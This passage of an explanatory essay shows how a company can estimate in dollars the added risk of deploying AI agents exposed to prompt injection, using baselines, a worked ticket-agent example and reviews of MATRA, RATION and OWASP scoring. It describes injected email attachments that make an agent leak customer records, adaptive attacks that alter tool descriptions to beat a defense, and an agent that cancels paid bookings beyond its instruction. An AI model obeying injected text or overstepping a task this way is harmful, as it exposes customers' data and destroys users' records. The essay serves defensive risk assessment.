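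One reply to the post points out that adding the shares together can also overstate the risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a dangerously powerful AI, and the first to succeed has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 89.28 percent with three developers and 86.4 percent with two, so the third adds only 2.88 points, compared with 72 for the first developer alone. The example is extreme, but the same reasoning applies to leaky agents. A stranger can steal the same contract only once, so adding up the agents' separate risks overstates the total, though only slightly when the risks are small and independent.

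This is a good argument for considering total risk as well as increments, but increments still matter because someone has to decide about each change separately. Williams and colleagues criticize comparisons with competitors but still consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure and easier to estimate than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also prefers it where AI worsens an existing risk, as with cyberattacks, but says the increase should be measured in absolute terms. For example, doubling a one-in-a-million chance of a leak matters less than raising a 10 percent chance to 11 percent.

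Some older industries limit total risk directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An operator can't justify exceeding the limit by pointing to a more dangerous plant nearby. AI developers and companies that use agents rarely have the accident records to set such precise limits. A company could still set a rougher limit, for example by allowing no more than three agents to read both customer data and outside email.

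### When the baseline itself needs fixing

An attacker's existing access may still be unacceptable even if an attack adds nothing to it. If a stranger can already get a company's contracts by calling the front desk, an assistant that leaks them may add little risk, but the contracts are poorly protected with or without the assistant.

The reference-agent baseline also doesn't detect a bad plan. If Alice's instructions tell the agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks, a stalker can get it without any injection, and the agent still counts as relatively secure. Dongol deals with this by separately checking how much the reference agent can disclose. If that agent can reveal no more than the calendar and the real agent is relatively secure, the real agent can reveal no more than the calendar, but Alice still has to decide whether that is too much.

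The no-agent baseline has the same weakness. An agent that pays 2 percent of fraudulent invoices looks good beside a clerk who pays 5 percent, but the company might do better to improve its checks on invoices, whether an agent or a clerk pays them. European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, the rule requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones, which is a more demanding baseline than whatever a company happens to have.

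Incremental comparison can make useful repairs look pointless. If a company uses two agents from different makers and both reliably leak the same contracts, fixing only one agent would not protect the contracts, because the other would still leak them. Each maker, assessing only its own agent, can therefore conclude that a fix is not worth making. The company can avoid this mistake by comparing the present situation with one in which both makers have fixed their agents.

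Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker there would have made no difference. Some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

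## Estimating the added risk of a deployment

Once a company has chosen a baseline, it can estimate an agent's added risk in dollars a year. The arithmetic is easy. Most of the work is finding out who can write to the agent and what those people could already do without it.

### The procedure

1. List every input the agent reads, such as tickets, emails, web pages and project files, and who can write to each.
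2. Record each group's existing access, including what its members could get by asking an employee.
3. List everything the agent can read and do. Include outbound channels that are easy to miss, such as images in its answers.
4. Work out what each group would gain if the agent followed its instructions.
5. Estimate each group's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from a success, both with the agent and in the baseline.
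6. Repeat the estimate with each safeguard the company might add.

The company has to estimate the added risk for each deployment, because two companies can use the same model and differ in everything else about the deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes a deployment by its model, the software that assembles the model's context, the data and tools the model can reach, the authority people have given it, and the human oversight around it.

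The fifth step supplies the numbers for this formula:

added yearly loss = Σ (N × p × L − N₀ × p₀ × L₀)

N is a group's number of attempts per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss from a success, all with the agent in place. N₀, p₀ and L₀ are the same quantities in the baseline. Σ is the sum over all the groups.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses nearly the same formula for criminals who attack with the help of AI. It first estimates the risk without AI, so that this can be subtracted later. It also splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI may draw in new attackers and may let existing ones work faster and so make more attempts.

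### The size of each group

Splitting N this way shows why it matters who can write to an input. Suppose a software company has 50,000 customers who can file support tickets, and 20 committers. If one customer in 10,000 turns hostile in a given year and makes two attempts, the company gets 10 hostile tickets a year. If one committer in 400 turns hostile in a given year and makes one attempt, the company gets 0.05 attempts a year from committers, or one every 20 years.

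In this example, a committer is 25 times as likely to turn hostile as a customer, but the company still gets 200 hostile tickets for every attack by a committer. If the ticket form is open to the public, the number of people who can submit tickets has no clear upper limit.

Some common scoring methods give group size much less weight than the formula above, in which a group a thousand times larger causes a thousand times the loss if its members are equally likely to attack and to succeed. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has a general *Risk Rating Methodology* that scores the size of the attacking group from 2 for developers to 9 for anonymous internet users. It also scores the access or resources an attack requires from 0 to 9. The analyst averages these two scores with six others to get a likelihood. If an attack that only developers with full access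 could carry out becomes possible for anybody on the internet, the likelihood therefore rises by only 2 points out of 9.

In OWASP's method, the analyst also rates the worst group of attackers instead of adding the groups together. This is reasonable because the method is meant to sort flaws into low, medium and high, but it can't produce an estimate of yearly loss.

### A worked example

Suppose the same company wants an agent to answer its support tickets in place of the staff who do it now, and a coding agent for its developers. The baseline is the company with neither agent. All the figures are invented.

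The ticket agent can look up customers' records, and a theft of those records would cost $200,000. An injection works 2 percent of the time. Staff can open the same records, and a stranger can talk them into revealing them 0.1 percent of the time. A hostile committer can do $500,000 of damage, and succeeds 90 percent of the time using the build script alone and 92 percent of the time when the coding agent is also available.

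| | Ticket senders | Committers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success with the agent | 2% | 92% |
| Chance of success in the baseline | 0.1% | 90% |
| Loss from a success | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Yearly loss with the agent | $40,000 | $23,000 |
| Yearly loss in the baseline | $2,000 | $22,500 |
| Added yearly loss | $38,000 | $500 |

For the tickets, the calculation is

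10 × 0.02 × $200,000 − 10 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $40,000 − $2,000 = $38,000.

Committers cause more than a third of the expected losses with the agents in place, but only about 1 percent of the added losses. If the company is worried about hostile committers, it should look at how it reviews code, since going without the coding agent would save it only $500 a year.

The $40,000 is a yearly average, based on one $200,000 theft about every five years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from about 1 percent with the staff to about 18 percent with the agent. A small company that could not survive a $200,000 loss should pay more attention to that chance than to the average.

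### Adding safeguards

Suppose the company limits the ticket agent's tools so that it can look up only a few records per ticket. An injection still works 2 percent of the time, but a successful one now costs the company $20,000. The yearly loss with the agent falls to $4,000, and the added loss falls to $2,000.

The company could instead buy a model that is harder to fool. If the new model halved the attack success rate to 1 percent, the added loss would be $18,000. It would have to cut the rate to 0.2 percent to reduce the loss as much as limiting the tools would.

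The $2,000 figure holds only if the agent replaces the staff completely. If employees still read every ticket and can open every record, an attacker can try to fool them as well. That adds about $2,000 to the yearly loss with the agent, so the added loss is about $4,000.

The limit on tools prevents $36,000 of losses a year, so it is worth having if it costs less than that a year, including the value of the work the agent can no longer do. In OWASP's example, a control that costs $100,000 and prevents $2,000 of fraud a year fails this test because it would take 50 years to pay for itself. OWASP adds that damage to a company's reputation could change the answer.

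A safeguard unrelated to the agent can also change the agent's added risk. Suppose the company starts requiring a second person to approve changes to the build script, and a hostile committer now succeeds that way only 10 percent of the time. With the coding agent available, the committer succeeds 60 percent of the time. The yearly loss with the agent falls from $23,000 to $15,000, so the company is safer than before. But the baseline loss falls to $2,500, so the loss that the agent adds rises from $500 to $12,500, which makes the agent the next risk to address.

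### Which inputs matter most

A company can find out which estimates deserve more work by changing them one at a time. The table shows the effect of dividing and multiplying each input by ten for the ticket agent without the limit on its tools.

| Input | Range | Added yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 to 100 | $3,800 to $380,000 |
| Chance of success with the agent | 0.2% to 20% | $2,000 to $398,000 |
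| Chance of fooling the staff | 0.01% to 1% | $39,800 down to $20,000 |
| Loss from a success | $20,000 to $2 million | $3,800 to $380,000 |

Even if the chance of fooling the staff is ten times higher than the company thinks, the agent still adds $20,000 a year to the risk. For this decision, the company therefore has little reason to commission an expensive study of how often strangers fool the support team.

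For committers, the baseline matters a great deal because the added loss is a small difference between two large numbers. If the build script worked 85 percent of the time instead of 90, the added loss would be $1,750 instead of $500. But if the build script works 90 percent of the time, even an agent that made every attack succeed would add only $2,500.

These calculations assume that the agent does not change the number of attempts, which may be wrong. Someone who would never try to con a support worker might paste a paragraph into a ticket to see what happens, especially after reading that it worked elsewhere. If the agent attracts 30 new attempts a year, the added loss is

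40 × 0.02 × $200,000 − 10 × 0.001 × $200,000 = $158,000.

An analyst who assumed 10 attempts both with and without the agent would miss $120,000 of this. Assuming 40 in both cases is a smaller mistake, because it subtracts the losses from 30 attempts that nobody would have made without the agent. The extra attempts may succeed less often than the first ones, since repeated attempts on the same agent tend to fail in the same places.

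New attempts matter even more for committers. If the coding agent looks like a quieter way to attack a colleague, and attempts rise from 0.05 to 0.06 a year, the added loss rises from $500 to $5,100. Nearly all of that comes from the extra attempts rather than the higher success rate. So even where the argument from existing access otherwise holds, an attack that gives insiders no new ability can still add risk by tempting more of them to try.

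### Finding the numbers

The company can estimate some inputs from its own data. Old tickets show roughly how many people have tried to trick the staff, and the number of records an agent can open gives some idea of the loss.

It is harder to estimate how often attacks on the agent would succeed. Published tests use particular attacks on particular setups, and their success rates vary widely. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) is close to the ticket example because it tested customer service agents against customers seeking a profit. However, it used only 10 scenarios and 100 conversations containing injections, and the agents could not run tools or retrieve documents. The paper describes its results as useful for comparing risks within the test, for instance to decide where to look first, but not for ranking real-world risks. The company would get a better estimate by attacking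 a copy of its own agent, with the agent's own tools and some fake records.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the resulting ranges, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

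A reviewer may accept whatever number is already on the page. Murray and colleagues tested this by giving a computer security expert 12 probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one expert.

They also discuss how finely to divide an attack into steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help. But a detailed model leaves out routes that nobody thought of, and an expert judging the attack as a whole might allow for them. In the ticket example, a single success rate from a realistic test is probably better than separate guesses about whether the agent reads the ticket, believes it and finds the records.

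### The attack-surface metric

People were trying to measure exposure to attack long before AI agents existed. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) proposed comparing versions of a program by how open they were to attack instead of by how many bugs people had found. A program's attack surface is, roughly, all the ways an attacker can send data into it or get data out.

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan et al., 2007) scores each of these ways by dividing the damage it could do by the effort of getting access to it. For example, a routine that runs with the rights of root, the administrator account on Unix systems, gets 5 for damage. Its score is 5 if anyone can reach it without logging in (an effort of 1), and about 1.7 if the attacker has to log in first (an effort of 3).

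Their method therefore takes existing access into account, but it divides where the added-risk formula subtracts. One of the programs they measured has routines that run as root and that only root can reach. Each of these routines scores 5 ÷ 5 = 1, but by the definition of added risk it should score 0, because root could do the same damage without it.

### MATRA

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for agents. The analyst starts with what the company could lose and works backward to the steps an attacker would need. The analyst rates each likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, and a table converts the pair into a risk from 1 to 9. If a step can happen in several ways, the easiest way determines its likelihood. If an attack needs several steps to succeed, the least likely step determines the likelihood of the whole attack.

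Van hamme and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary developer who runs a booking website and uses OpenClaw to answer customers' emails and manage the database. In one scenario, a customer sends an email attachment containing hidden instructions, and the agent sends back other customers' records. They rate this risk at 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network connection doesn't lower the rating, because the agent's email and chat tools work outside the sandbox. The risk falls to 3 if the developer both restricts whom the agent can email and uses software to remove suspicious web addresses from its messages. The chance of a successful injection stays high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails.

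Another scenario is an accident that involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent also cancels the paid ones. Giving the agent a read-only database account reduces this risk from 6 to 3. That would prevent the accident, but it would also prevent the agent from canceling the unpaid bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also list a milder option, in which a person confirms each change before it takes effect.

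In its last step, MATRA compares the same agent with and without a safeguard. It doesn't subtract the risk that would exist without the agent. A developer writing the database command by hand might also forget to exclude the paid bookings, and a customer might talk the developer into revealing somebody's details. The ratings are positions on a scale, so a fall from 6 to 3 doesn't mean the expected loss has halved.

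### RATION

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk" in a narrower sense, for something software can measure while the agent is working. Some limits come from the user's request. If the user asks for an email to one address, the agent may write only to that address. Other limits come from earlier attack-free runs of similar tasks, and are based on which tools the agent used, how many calls it made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted an outsider, and how much text the model processed. The limits on these quantities are normally set so that 95 percent of the earlier runs would have stayed within them.

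The software blocks a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool not on the list. If the agent only exceeds one of the counts, the software makes it reconsider and then raises that limit by half, to avoid repeatedly interrupting a long but legitimate task.

In the hardest of four tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 percent, and the agent completed slightly more of its users' tasks under attack than it had without the defense. In the other three tests, the success rate was at most 1.4 percent. Du and colleagues also ran attacks designed to beat RATION in one part of the hardest test. Two automated methods succeeded 12.0 and 15.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent for attacks not tailored to the defense. Most of the successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which the researchers had assumed an attacker couldn't change.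 When they added a check on the descriptions, both rates fell to 1.2 percent.

RATION's comparison with earlier runs is a little like the reference-agent baseline, because it looks for behavior that the agent would not normally show. But it does not account for who wrote the injected text or what that person could already do. It also does not measure how severe the harm is, so a forbidden email counts the same whether it contains a lunch menu or the customer database.

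Its results can still go into the formula as a change in p. If RATION reduced the success rate of attacks on the ticket agent in the same proportion as in the hardest test, from 2 to about 0.85 percent, the added loss would fall from $38,000 to about $15,000. It is uncertain whether the same proportion would hold for a different agent.

### OWASP's scores for agents

OWASP also has a scoring system for flaws in agents, called AIVSS, which is at version 0.8. The analyst begins with the flaw's CVSS score and adds an "agentic uplift":

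uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (F ÷ 10) × T

F is the sum of ten scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for features of the agent, such as how much it does without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps memories between sessions. T is 0.97 if someone has shown that the attack works and 1 if criminals are already using it. The analyst then multiplies the total by a number ranging from 0.67 for strong safeguards to 1 for weak ones or none.

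In one of OWASP's examples, an outsider gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but F is 6.5, and the final score is 7.1. In another, a disgruntled employee with high privileges plants false material in a company database, and the agent that relies on it leaks internal information. That score rises from 5.8 to 8.9. The employee might have been able to leak the same information directly, but this doesn't affect the uplift.

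The initial CVSS score excludes access the attacker already had, but the uplift can undo this because it is largest when the CVSS score is low. Suppose an administrator uses an agent to read files on their own machine. The CVSS score is 0, but with the same F of 6.5, the formula gives 10 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 6.3, which is medium severity for an attack that gains nothing. An analyst would probably never score such a case, but the formula allows it.

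The scoring also seems to limit the effect of safeguards too much. Strong safeguards can reduce a score by at most a third, although weaker tools would lower F as well. In the ticket example, restricting the tools cut the yearly loss with the agent by 90 percent. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and says it will adjust the value as companies report their experience. It also warns against averaging the scores or treating a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4.

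| Method | What it produces | Does it subtract a baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-surface metric | Totals for comparing similar programs | No, but it divides by the effort of getting access |
| Murray and colleagues' risk models | Yearly damage | Yes, the damage from attackers with little or no AI |
| MATRA | A risk from 1 to 9 for each kind of harm | No, but it compares an agent with and without safeguards |
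| RATION | Limits on an agent during a task | No, but it compares the agent with its own earlier runs |
| AIVSS | A severity from 0 to 10 | Only in the CVSS score it starts from |

Of the models covered here, only those by Murray and colleagues estimate what the formula requires, and they treat AI as a tool for attackers. So a company assessing its own agent has to supply the other baseline itself.

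### The objection that the numbers are guesses

There is good evidence for the objection that a dollar figure calculated from six guesses is still a guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which applied Murray and colleagues' method to nine kinds of attack, advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions yet. Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI on one of these attacks, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Two such quantities, the number of attempts and the loss from a success, are among the inputs that matter most in the ticket example.

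Rankings can be unreliable too. Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, and varied the gaps between the scores for different levels of access without changing the levels' order. Wu-FTPD had the larger attack surface with one choice of gaps (444.6 to 349.7), but ProFTPD did with another (1,785.3 to 1,672.1), and nobody could say which choice was right. When they did the same with two mail servers, the ranking almost never changed, because one server had many more ways in and out.

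The ranking of tickets above committers is more like the mail server case. With the other figures unchanged, tickets would add as little risk as committers only if hostile tickets fell from 10 a year to about one every seven or eight years, which is hard to believe for a form that anyone can fill in.

Many decisions also need only a rough estimate. Suppose the limit on the ticket agent's tools costs $5,000 a year and prevents 90 percent of the loss with the agent. It pays for itself if that loss would otherwise be more than about $5,600. The estimated loss was $40,000, but the limit would be worth having whether the true figure was $20,000 or $80,000. A decision about how much insurance to buy would need a much better estimate.

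People who don't estimate risk with a guessed number usually use a guessed word instead. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction that damage will rise tenfold. Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two managers who argue about whether the ticket agent is "high risk" may find that they disagree only about how many people will attack it, which the company can count. If the company expected 10 hostile tickets a year but finds 60 in its logs from the first three months, it can put the new figure into the formula and check whether the limit on the agent's tools is still enough.
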